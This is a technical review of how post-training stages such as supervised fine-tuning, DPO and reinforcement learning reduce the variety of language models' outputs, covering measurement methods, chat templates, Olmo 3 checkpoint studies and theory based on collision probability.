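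Commenters raised two objections. The first was that the post had used davinci as the base model, but both later models descend from code-davinci-002. After the post's author switched to the right base model, there was no longer a prompt on which the base model was clearly the most predictable. The second was that the entropy of the next token can stay high while every reply ends up in the same place. For example, OpenAI researchers once overtrained a model on a reward for positive sentiment, and it ended every story at a wedding party, though such a model can still word each sentence in many ways. The same commenter had also found poems from text-davinci-003 much more alike than those from text-davinci-002.

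The follow-up therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that a model fine-tuned without RLHF can strongly favor one number, and that a model trained with RLHF need not. The post also argued that RLHF's KL penalty should keep a model's entropy close to the base model's. That argument is weak because the penalty usually measures distance from the SFT model, and because with a small β the optimal distribution can be far narrower than the reference model's, whichever reference is used.

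### What to hold fixed

In a fair comparison, all the models start from the same base model, and the researcher has a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from every stage of training and knows what data each stage used. The models get the same prompts in the same format, with the same sampling settings, and write replies of similar length. The mix-up over davinci and the unknown sources of the FeedME samples show why the base model and the data matter, but the other conditions are just as easy to break.

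Researchers need intermediate checkpoints to tell which training stage caused a change. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares base models only with their finished instruction-tuned versions. It finds lower answer entropy after tuning for every model and benchmark, but the drop could come from SFT or from a later stage.

Changing the prompt can reverse the ranking of two models. When Janus prompted the models to imitate a Python interpreter printing a random integer, text-davinci-002 gave a flatter distribution than davinci. A researcher who used only that prompt would conclude that fine-tuning had made the model more random. Embedding the same code in a chat made the effect much weaker.

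A low sampling temperature can make a base model look collapsed. Janus found that text-davinci-002 kept ending one story, about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, with the narrator leaving. The 2023 post reported the same ending in six of ten completions from the base model davinci, but those completions were sampled at a temperature of 0.3. That temperature turns the earlier 50/30/20 split between fruits into 81/15/4, so it may explain some of the repetition.

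Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled all their models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, although the recommended temperature for their base model is 1.0. Using the same settings for every model allows a like-for-like comparison, but measuring the output distribution itself would require a temperature of 1 and no top-p truncation.

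Reply length affects measurements of diversity. Long replies reuse common phrases, which lowers the share of distinct ones. Researchers also compare meanings using models that read only a limited number of tokens, so two essays that differ only past that limit could count as identical. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) lists this among its limitations because its wordier models wrote replies that exceeded the limit.

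### The chat template

A chat template is the fixed text, including special markers, that surrounds each message and shows where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. Fine-tuning usually includes the template in every training example, and it has a large effect on the variety of the model's outputs.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same instructions with their full template and with no template, on nine tasks ranging from commonsense questions to stories and book recommendations. Replies were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. Scrambling the special markers, or replacing them with the plain words "user" and "assistant", still left replies less varied than the bare instruction did. The template lowered token entropy, most of all near the start of the reply, and weakened the effect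 of raising the temperature.

Using the template for only one of two models can badly distort a comparison, as their results on a story completion task show. Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had no preference training, scored 0.39 for variety of meaning with its template and 0.56 without it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had also gone through preference training, scored 0.19 with its template and 0.38 without it. The SFT model is well ahead in either format, but anyone who applied the template only to the SFT model would compare 0.39 with 0.38 and see almost no difference.

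Prompting with the bare instruction isn't clearly fairer, because removing the template can switch off part of what post-training taught. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on instructions in the template. It then solved 39% of a set of school mathematics problems with the template and 24% without it, while the untuned base model solved 26%. Results were similar on a test of following precise instructions, but on a coding test the model did better without the template. Some of the variety that returns with a bare prompt may therefore be base-model behaviour.

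The team also trained a version on the same instructions with no template at any point. It solved 44% of the mathematics problems, and its replies were more varied than the templated model's on eight of the nine tasks. So training on instruction data doesn't have to reduce variety as much as it does when every example uses the same template.

It is probably best to run each model with and without its template and report both results. *"As a Language Model..."* (2026), a study of how models refer to themselves, does this to separate what is learned in the weights from the format in which people use the model. Base models are still hard to compare fairly. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* ran its base model on plain text and its instruction-tuned model in a template. The paper notes that the judge may have scored the base model lower because of its formatting,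 and that the two models also differ in competence.

A model labeled "base" still needs checking before it is used as a baseline. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that the base version of Qwen3-8B already used its chat template correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only after its output layer was trained. A base model that can already use the format may have seen a good deal of chat text in pretraining. If so, it poorly represents a model before instruction training, and a comparison with it will tend to understate what that training changed.

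Templates may also help explain the complaint that different companies' models all give the same answers. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. With templates, the models mostly described time as a river or a weaver. Without them, the models also described it as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

### Public checkpoint series

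OpenAI moved to withdraw code-davinci-002 in March 2023, and researchers have since relied mostly on models whose developers publish the weights from each stage.

The simplest series of checkpoints runs from Mistral's base model, Mistral-7B, to Zephyr. Hugging Face trained Mistral-7B with SFT on dialogues that ChatGPT had written, then applied DPO, using GPT-4's ratings to pick the preferred replies. The series has one checkpoint before SFT, one after SFT and one after DPO. But Mistral never published the pretraining data, and both later stages train in tendencies from OpenAI's models.

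The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 2 with its training data, and the model's training adds a stage of RLVR after DPO. The developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives scores for each stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the starting checkpoint and dataset for every stage of the smallest model, which has one billion parameters. That model's pipeline can also be rerun from partway through pretraining with some of the data replaced, and this kind of experiment can establish a cause.

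Olmo 2 allows fairly safe comparisons between training stages within one model size, but not between sizes. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which documents the training data, shows that each size had its own preference dataset. The 13-billion-parameter model also had two extra rounds of RLVR on mathematics. The developers chose the 32-billion-parameter model's settings separately and used GRPO instead of PPO for its RLVR stage. If this model had a narrower output distribution than the 7-billion-parameter one, size would be only one of several possible reasons.

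Olmo 3 is the most informative of the three because it has several training branches that all go back to one base model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes these branches, and Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints at the 7-billion-parameter size.

- Think learns to reason at length before answering. Its SFT data consists of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, and DPO and RLVR follow.
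- Instruct answers directly. It goes through the same three stages, with SFT data from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

Researchers can therefore compare the same methods on different data, and can also study reinforcement learning without prior SFT. Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT reduced variety more in Think than in Instruct, while DPO reduced it more in Instruct.

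The comparison is imperfect, however. Instruct's SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, so the Instruct SFT checkpoint has had two rounds of SFT, the first on Think's data. The reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, so the comparison can't test predictions about β. Six of the 15 test sets also overlap with the post-training data, by 7% to 30%, although Karouzos and colleagues saw the same patterns on the uncontaminated sets.

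All three series have two limits. DPO always comes after SFT, so its measured effect depends on how much variety SFT has left to remove. None of the series includes RLHF in the original sense, with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons, so they are good evidence about DPO and RLVR but only indirect evidence about the method behind InstructGPT.

### Counting kinds of reply

Suppose a researcher asks two models which pet to get and samples ten replies from each. The first model recommends a dog eight times, a cat once and a rabbit once. The second recommends a dog four times, a cat three times and a rabbit three times. Both models give the same three answers, but the first model's replies are much more concentrated on one of them.

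We can measure this with collision probability, the chance that two replies drawn independently in these proportions are of the same kind. It is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66 for the first model and 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 for the second. Its reciprocal is the effective number of kinds, which is how many equally common kinds would give the same collision probability. The first model has about 1.5 and the second about 2.9.

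| Measure | Split 8/1/1 | Split 4/3/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Effective number, from collisions | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Entropy of the kinds (bits) | 0.92 | 1.57 |
| Effective number, from entropy | 1.9 | 3.0 |

The two effective numbers differ because entropy gives more weight to rare answers. Both depend on sample size. Ten replies can contain at most ten kinds of answer, even if the model could give a thousand. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of samples from each model.

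Replies about pets are easy to sort into kinds, but essays and stories are much harder. The measures below differ mainly in how they sort texts.

**Token entropy** is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. Adding it up over the tokens in each reply, then averaging over many sampled replies, gives the entropy of the whole output distribution. This requires no judgement about meaning, but it treats "get a dog" and "buy a dog" as different replies. It also requires access to the probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned only some of them, so the 2023 post could give only a range for its entropies.

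**Distinct n-grams** measures variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total. A related measure, self-BLEU, scores how much each reply overlaps with the others, so a high value means low variety. Since long texts repeat themselves more, Karouzos and colleagues use a version called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD:

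EAD = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T])

U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number of n-grams, and V is the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different items in T random draws from a vocabulary of size V. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 n-grams, the correction raises the score by about 2.5%, so it matters mainly for long outputs.

**Embedding distance** measures variety of meaning. A separate model turns each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The score is the average of 1 − cos(a, b) over all pairs of replies, where cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. A score near 0 means that all the replies have much the same meaning. The 2023 post describes trying this approach with OpenAI's embeddings and giving up because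 similar completions came out far apart. Scores also depend on the embedding model, so those from Yun and colleagues can't be compared with those from Karouzos and colleagues, who used a different one.

**The Vendi score** turns the same similarities into an effective number of kinds. For K replies, it uses the eigenvalues, λ, of the matrix of pairwise cosines divided by K. These act like the shares of separate kinds, and the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), which runs from 1 to K. If all dog replies were identical and unrelated to the other replies, the eigenvalues for the first model would be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, giving the score of 1.9 in the table. As Karouzos and colleagues point out, the Vendi score uses the same similarities as embedding distance, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

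Other measures use a classifier or another language model to judge the replies. Karouzos and colleagues use a classifier that judges whether one reply implies or contradicts another. On their scale, replies that imply each other score near 0, unrelated ones near 1 and contradictory ones above 1. Yun and colleagues had GPT-4o label the topic of each reply and computed the entropy of the labels. Their formula can't give a value above 1, but they report values as high as 4.8, so their figures are safer to use for ranking than for measuring how large the differences are.

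*"I've Seen How This Goes"* (2026) measures how unlikely each reply is under a language model, given the earlier replies. It uses a base model because a fine-tuned one might assign higher probability to text that resembles its own training data, which is the same bias the researcher is trying to measure.

### Within one prompt and across prompts

All these measures can be applied to many replies to the same prompt, to measure variety within a prompt, or to one reply to each of many prompts, to measure variety across prompts.

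When a model correctly answers a hundred different sums, its answers don't vary within a prompt but vary widely across prompts, which is what users want. The wedding-party model was at fault for doing the opposite. Its stories could differ in detail, but different prompts led to the same ending. Janus saw a milder case, in which "are AIs real?" got almost the same template answer as "are bugs real?".

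The entropy of replies pooled over all prompts equals the average entropy of replies to a single prompt plus the information that a reply gives about which prompt it answers. Training can therefore make replies to each prompt less varied and more specific to that prompt without changing the pooled entropy.

### When wording and meaning disagree

Responses can differ a lot in wording but little in meaning, or the reverse. "Get a dog", "consider adopting a puppy" and "a canine companion would suit you" share almost no words but give the same advice, so they score as varied on measures of wording and narrow on measures of meaning. In "I'd suggest a dog because it will keep you company", replacing the word "dog" is enough to change the advice.

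This happens with real models. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

EAD may rise partly because post-training reduces repetition within replies. Base models often get stuck in loops, and the 2023 post shows davinci repeating the same few sentences. EAD pools the n-grams of all replies, so ten looping stories about ten different subjects can score low. Post-training that stops the loops raises the score even if all the stories become alike. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* fits this explanation. After instruction tuning, the variety of words in the models' written reasoning rose in some cases and fell in others, but variety between pieces of reasoning, measured with self-BLEU, fell for every model and benchmark.

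None of these measures separates useful variety from a base model's mistakes and junk. Where answers can be checked, Karouzos and colleagues compute embedding distance twice, once over all replies and once over only the correct ones. If the second figure drops from one model to another, the correct answers have become less varied. Stories and questions of opinion can't be checked this way, so researchers have to report quality alongside variety and argue about which losses of variety matter.

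## Measuring how much variety each training stage removes

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran the first controlled comparison of how SFT and RLHF affect variety. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and trained the SFT model against it, using PPO with β = 0.05. To measure variety, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

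They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the SFT model writes n summaries (here 16) and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This method uses the reward model's scores without training the SFT model on them, so it helps show whether a loss of variety comes from the reward model or from PPO.

### Within one post and across posts

RLHF made summaries of the same post far more alike, in both wording and meaning. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of open models, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The same pattern appeared at every size. These are the scores for the largest OPT model, where higher means more varied:

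| Measure | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (EAD) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning (embedding distance) | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model wrote 16 nearly identical summaries of the same post, but it still wrote different summaries for different posts. The repetition may not be much of a problem for this task, since most users want one good summary.

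Kirk and colleagues believe they were the first to show rigorously that RLHF also makes replies to different prompts more alike, but their evidence for this is much weaker. The effect is small in LLaMA and shrinks as OPT models get larger. Embedding distance across posts falls from 0.73 to 0.63 in the smallest OPT model and doesn't fall in the largest. In LLaMA, best-of-16 kept at least about as much variety of wording and meaning across posts as SFT did, so they conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the drop.

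Some of their tests showed no loss of variety. When a classifier judged whether LLaMA's summaries implied or contradicted each other, SFT and RLHF scored about the same. The team also found no meaningful difference in variety between models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, fail on long answers, and that RLHF's longer answers further complicate the comparison. Another possible reason is that the SFT baseline in the instruction experiment already lacked variety, because its example answers came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO.

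### Better generalisation, on a different task

With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF beat SFT on Reddit posts, on news articles that neither model had trained on, and on instructions. The usual summary of this work is that RLHF reduces variety but improves generalisation, meaning performance on prompts unlike the training data, though the evidence for these two effects comes mostly from different tasks.

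On summarisation, RLHF reduced variety, and performance fell by a similar amount for RLHF and supervised fine-tuning when the models summarised news instead of Reddit posts. On instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no loss of variety, and RLHF generalised distinctly better to instructions with several steps. Their data therefore don't show that a model has to lose variety to generalise better.

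Using GPT-4 as the judge is also a weak point in the news results. In a small check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the human reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time. Human raters preferred each to the reference 30% of the time. With so few articles, this could be chance, but it means RLHF's advantage on news depends on GPT-4's preferences.

### A stronger penalty that left less variety

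Kirk and colleagues also trained LLaMA with the penalty β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher penalties gave less variety within each prompt and generally worse summaries. One would expect more variety, because the optimal distribution moves towards the SFT model as β rises, and the SFT model was much more varied.

Training clearly missed a broader target here, and Kirk and colleagues don't identify the cause. The sweep is a good reason not to assume that a developer can restore variety by raising β, but one sweep on one model and one task is not enough to show that KL penalties never protect variety.

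### Following Olmo 3 through its stages

Kirk and colleagues used the SFT model as their baseline, so they couldn't measure how much variety SFT itself had removed. Other researchers disagreed about which stage was responsible for the loss, as Karouzos and colleagues note in reviewing their work. In creative tasks, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing mode collapse in the fine-tuning of large language models*, traced the loss to the reward step. In story writing, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO. In reasoning, Dang and colleagues (2025) traced the loss to SFT.

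Karouzos and colleagues measured variety at every training stage in one model family, Olmo 3. They sampled 16 replies per prompt from 13 checkpoints on 15 tests, most with about 500 prompts, covering summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and contested topics. The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average distance.

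| Branch | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL straight from the base model) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Both full pipelines produce models with much less variety than the base model. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different kinds of reply in a sample. For 16 replies, it is about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for either finished model. For stories, it falls from 6.9 to 2.6. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time.

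The Instruct row is easy to misread. It suggests that SFT on Instruct's broader data removed 38% of the variety, but Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% left. In the order in which training happened, the sequence is:

1. The base model has 100%.
2. SFT on Think's data takes it to 38%.
3. SFT on Instruct's data brings it back up to 62%.
4. DPO takes it down to 39%.
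5. Reinforcement learning takes it to 34%.

The second round of SFT increased variety on 13 of the 15 tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, embedding distance fell from 0.35 in the base model to 0.12, then rose to 0.33. Karouzos and colleagues report a median recovery of 40% of the lost variety, but they put more weight on the comparison between the two branches. The recovery is arguably more informative, because it shows that SFT can add variety as well as remove it. However, the examples may not be the only reason for the recovery, because Karouzos and colleagues note that retraining an already collapsed model could have its own effect.

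Some of the regained variety comes from wrong answers. The Instruct SFT model gets 56% of a set of algebra problems right, and the Think SFT model gets 76%. But errors can't explain all of it, because variety also doubled among the correct algebra answers alone, from 0.051 to 0.110, close to the base model's 0.119.

### DPO after two kinds of SFT

DPO removed 23 of Instruct's 62 points of variety (37%), but only 4 of Think's 38 (about 10%). Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think having little variety left to lose, which explains only part of it, because DPO also removed a smaller share of what Think had.

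They add that when a model is already narrow, the preferred and rejected replies are both close to what it would say anyway, which leaves DPO little to change. That would make sense if the model had written the replies itself, but many of Olmo 3's preference pairs match a reply from a large Qwen model with one from a tiny Qwen model, and those replies differ just as much however narrow Olmo is. The two branches also used different preference data. Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models, either of which could explain some of the gap.

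These averages combine very different results from individual tests. In Instruct, DPO removed 63% of the base model's variety on a test of predicting what a program will output and 53% on summaries of news articles, but only 2% on a general test of chatbot requests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. A study that used only one of these tests could have concluded that DPO removes most of the variety, removes almost none, or restores some.

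### What the 93% for RL-Zero is worth

The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence than it seems that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety and that SFT and DPO do the damage. Most of these runs changed the model very little, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. The base model solves 56% of GSM8K, the RL-Zero models solve between 50% and 61%, and Think solves 93%. On stories, the judge preferred RL-Zero to the base model about half the time, as one would expect if the two were equally good.

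One RL-Zero model, the Olmo 3.1 version trained on code, improved from below 20% to about 67% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and its overall embedding distance stayed slightly above the base model's. Among its correct programs, however, the distance fell from 0.12 to 0.07, which indicates some narrowing that the overall distance doesn't show.

Karouzos and colleagues also found that the run that rewarded following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while the run that rewarded working code kept 88%. They take this as a sign that more specific rewards narrow a model more, but the evidence is fragile. The instruction-following run's average is raised a lot by a single test, on which its variety doubled. The code run with more training steps was also more varied than the shorter one on all the tests of summaries, instructions, stories and contested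 topics, although more training on a narrowing reward should have made it less varied.

The small effect of reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 doesn't contradict the large effect that Kirk and colleagues found for RLHF, because the two teams used different rewards. Most of Olmo 3's rewards are checks such as passing a test, although a language model scores the replies for general chat, and none comes from a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Kirk and colleagues trained on a task with no single right answer, where a reward model can give one good reply a higher score than another, while a pass-or-fail check would give both the same score.

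### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

When a model stops making mistakes, its replies become less varied, and that loss of variety is not a concern. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue that much of the reported loss is of this kind. Karouzos and colleagues cite this argument and checked it by comparing the embedding distance among all replies with the distance among correct replies, on six tests whose answers a program can verify.

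On GSM8K, the distance among all replies fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think. Among correct replies it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050, so about 70% of the loss remains when counting only correct replies. The same calculation gives 95% for a test of following precise instructions and 65% for MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. Karouzos and colleagues give lower shares in their text: 83% for instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The ranking is the same either way, so it is more reliable than the percentages.

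The comparison also has a bias that is hard to remove. A problem counts towards the second figure only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts. The base model does this on fewer, and presumably easier, problems than Think, so the two averages cover different sets of problems.

The choice of measure also matters for code. Karouzos and colleagues broke correct programs into their nested parts and measured the distance between two programs by how few parts they shared. On MBPP, this distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think. A text embedding can miss this narrowing because two programs that solve the same problem in different ways use much of the same vocabulary.

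The narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample a model many times. Majority voting, a common method, takes the most frequent of 16 answers. It raises the base model's GSM8K score from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%, though Think has less room to improve. It is fairer to compare the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics with Think when its reasoning is switched off, because both score about 49% on the algebra problems. The RL-Zero model has about twice the variety among correct answers, and voting raises its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think without reasoning.

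Voting can also lower accuracy. It did so for nearly every model on TruthfulQA, because the most common answer was often the misconception the question was designed to draw out.

The losses are among the largest on questions of opinion, which have no correct answers to separate out. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, the finished Think and Instruct models both kept only 22% of the base model's variety. Think's replies still contradicted one another nearly as much as the base model's did, but Instruct's contradicted one another less. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a range of viewpoints or just inconsistency.

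### Switching off the reasoning

Think models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and this reasoning could be why their answers are alike. A model that always reasons its way to the best option will give that option every time, even if its answers would vary without the reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so that the model had to answer at once.

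Suppressing the model's reasoning hardly changed variety on most tests. On GSM8K, variety went from 0.051 to 0.052, although accuracy dropped by 18 points. HumanEval was an exception, with variety falling by half. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that suppressing the reasoning never restores variety, and that the loss of variety is therefore in the model's weights.

Their results for summaries say otherwise:

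| Source of the texts | Base model | Think | Think, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

On Reddit posts, almost all the lost variety returned, but the summaries got worse. The share that the judge preferred to the human reference fell from 38% to 12.5%, and on CNN/DailyMail it fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the regained variety probably comes from bad summaries. The same is probably true of the base model, which won only 26% of the comparisons on Reddit posts and whose variety is the baseline for every loss in the study. The conclusion holds for mathematics and code, but for summaries the reasoning seems to cause much of the narrowing.

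The team also checked whether their low sampling temperature could explain the losses. The base model's embedding distance was about an eighth higher at its recommended settings, a difference far too small to explain a 62% loss.

### Is there a floor?

Both branches finish with about a third of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the training data determine when a model loses its variety but not how much it has left at the end. They suggest that changing the final amount will require changing the algorithm, for example by dropping the KL penalty, as in RL-Zero.

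The Think and Instruct branches of Olmo 3 ended with similar variety, but this is weak evidence for a general limit because the branches aren't independent. Instruct passed through the Think SFT checkpoint, then went through DPO on many of the same prompts and the same kind of reinforcement learning. RL-Zero differs because it skipped SFT and DPO. The lack of a KL penalty can't explain this difference, since none of the reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 had one.

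### What supervised fine-tuning does on its own

If SFT on one dataset removes variety and SFT on another restores it, the data should help predict which will happen. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, analyze this using collision probability, the chance that two independent replies match. They compare the model's collision probability with that of its target, the distribution that the example answers come from. The model is too uniform if its replies match more often than the target's, and too varied if they match less often.

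Imagine training the same model many times on fresh samples from the target. Let p(y) be the target's probability for reply y, and b(y) the bias, meaning the trained models' average probability for y minus p(y). Then

average C(model) − C(target) = variance + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y) b(y)

Here C is collision probability, and the variance measures how much the models' probabilities differ from one run to the next. The variance and the squared bias can't be negative, so they can only raise C, which means less variety. The last term is positive when the model gives too much probability to common replies and negative when it gives them too little.

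In the fruit example, people answer apple, pear and plum in proportions of 50/30/20, so the target's collision probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A model that hasn't learned anything and gives each fruit a probability of one third has a collision probability of 0.33. It is too varied because its last term, −0.093, outweighs its squared bias of 0.047.

A learner with no bias would simply copy the proportions in its sample. With ten people's answers, its collision probability averages 0.38 + 0.62/10 = 0.44, because small samples are lopsided by chance. With one person's answer, it is exactly 1. This happens when a model memorises a single example answer for each prompt. The model then gives the same answer every time, even though the people who wrote the answers disagreed and nothing in the loss function favours less variety.

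### A bound on the gap

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model's variety can be from the target's:

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target || model)

Collision probability is an average, over pairs of replies, of a number between 0 and 1. It can therefore differ between two distributions over pairs by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions over pairs. Because the two replies in a pair are independent, that KL divergence is twice the KL divergence for a single reply, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-reply KL divergence. The argument also works if similarity is a matter of degree, as with embeddings.

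The quantity under the square root is the forward KL that SFT minimises, in natural-log units. If SFT reduces it to 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1, so a model that fits its target very closely can't be collapsed relative to it.

The bound is useful for single tokens and survey answers but almost useless for long replies such as essays. The KL divergence of a whole reply is the sum over its tokens, so an average of 0.01 per token comes to 2 over 200 tokens. The bound then allows a gap of 1.4, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

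Pinsker's inequality holds for the KL divergence in either direction, so the same reasoning applies to the reverse KL in RLHF's penalty. An RLHF model is guaranteed to have similar variety to its SFT model only when the divergence over the whole reply is well below 1.

### Survey answers and programs

Skobelev and colleagues first tested the theory on two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 10,000 small models, 100 at each of 100 dataset sizes. Models that started from random weights were too varied on the smallest datasets and too uniform on most of the others. This supports their claim that SFT has no built-in tendency to increase or reduce variety, although with limited data the models were more often too uniform.

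They then fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen, on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt contained a description of a demographic group, a survey question and its answer options. The team computed the model's collision probability from its probabilities for those options, and divided it by the rate at which two real members of the group gave the same answer. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the group's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as the group.

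Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to 1, but a little fine-tuning moved it further away, with a ratio of 2.2 on the US General Social Survey. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

A model can have a matching ratio and still answer differently from people. If it answered apple, pear and plum in proportions of 20/30/50, it would have the same collision probability as the people in the example but rank the fruits in the opposite order. The medians also give little information about the questions on which a model does worst.

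On CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, the team measured how much programs varied by the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into another's. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen models' programs were more varied than the human ones and the Gemma models' were less varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 means equal variety. After SFT on human solutions, the ratios for all four models moved towards 1. This comparison covers only programs that Python could parse, and before fine-tuning one model produced enough of those on only 986 of the 2,647 problems. The shift remained when the team compared each model on the same problems before and after fine-tuning.

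These experiments show that SFT on varied human answers can increase the variety of a model's outputs when earlier training has left them too similar. The second round of SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct had much the same effect, with examples that came partly from other models. The four models in the experiments had already been through instruction tuning, so the results don't show what SFT does to a base model.

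### Why studies of supervised fine-tuning disagree

Several groups treat narrowing under SFT as a fault in the method, and some, including Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, have proposed changing the loss to protect variety. But Karouzos and colleagues report that Guo and colleagues (2025) found SFT had little effect on diversity, and Skobelev and colleagues found that ordinary SFT brings diversity to the right level.

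Much of this disagreement is about the baseline. Suppose a base model answers 50/30/20, and a developer fine-tunes it on the output of a teacher model that answers apple 90% of the time and the other two 5% each. If SFT works perfectly, the student also answers 90/5/5. It then has exactly as much variety as its target, but its collision probability is more than double the base model's (0.815 versus 0.38). Skobelev and colleagues measure against the target and Karouzos and colleagues against the base model, so both could be right about this student.

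The rest of the disagreement is probably about what the SFT data contain.

| SFT data | Who wrote the answers | Variety after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and CodeNet | many people per question or problem | close to the human level |
| Reddit summaries | many people, in one pass through the data | much higher than after RLHF |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | several sources, including GPT models | 62% of the base model's, up from 38% |
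| Olmo 3 Think | two reasoning models | 38% of the base model's |

The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it. The Olmo datasets differ in much more than the number of sources. Think's examples contain long reasoning and Instruct's don't, and the two rounds of SFT started from different models. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want variety to avoid using only one or two teachers, but say this still needs to be tested by changing the data directly. A simpler check would be to sample the two teachers on the same 15 tests. If their answers are as narrow as Think's, the narrowness comes from the teachers, but if they are much more varied, SFT removed some of that variety.

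Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with RLHF under conditions that were nearly ideal for SFT to keep variety. They used summaries by many human writers, without repeated passes that would let the model memorise them. The gap in variety they found between SFT and RLHF might be a good deal smaller if the SFT data came from a chatbot, as it now usually does.

### Different companies, similar answers

Teacher models whose answers vary little might also help explain why models from different companies resemble each other. Karouzos and colleagues report that *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found highly similar outputs across a wide range of model families and sizes. Developers who fine-tune on answers from the same few teachers give their models overlapping targets, and training that fits those targets more closely would make the models more alike.

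Similarity between models is different from variety within one model. If one company's model always recommends a dog and another's always recommends a cat, neither has any variety, but they never give the same answer. If both recommend dogs 40% of the time, cats 30% and rabbits 30%, each is fairly varied, but switching between them gives a user no additional variety.

Similarity between different companies' finished models doesn't show which training stage produced it. It could come from pretraining, since companies use much of the same web text, or from preference training, since their raters may well have similar tastes. Comparing several companies' base models with one another, then their SFT models, then their preference-trained models, would show at which stage the answers converge, but this requires checkpoints that most companies don't release.

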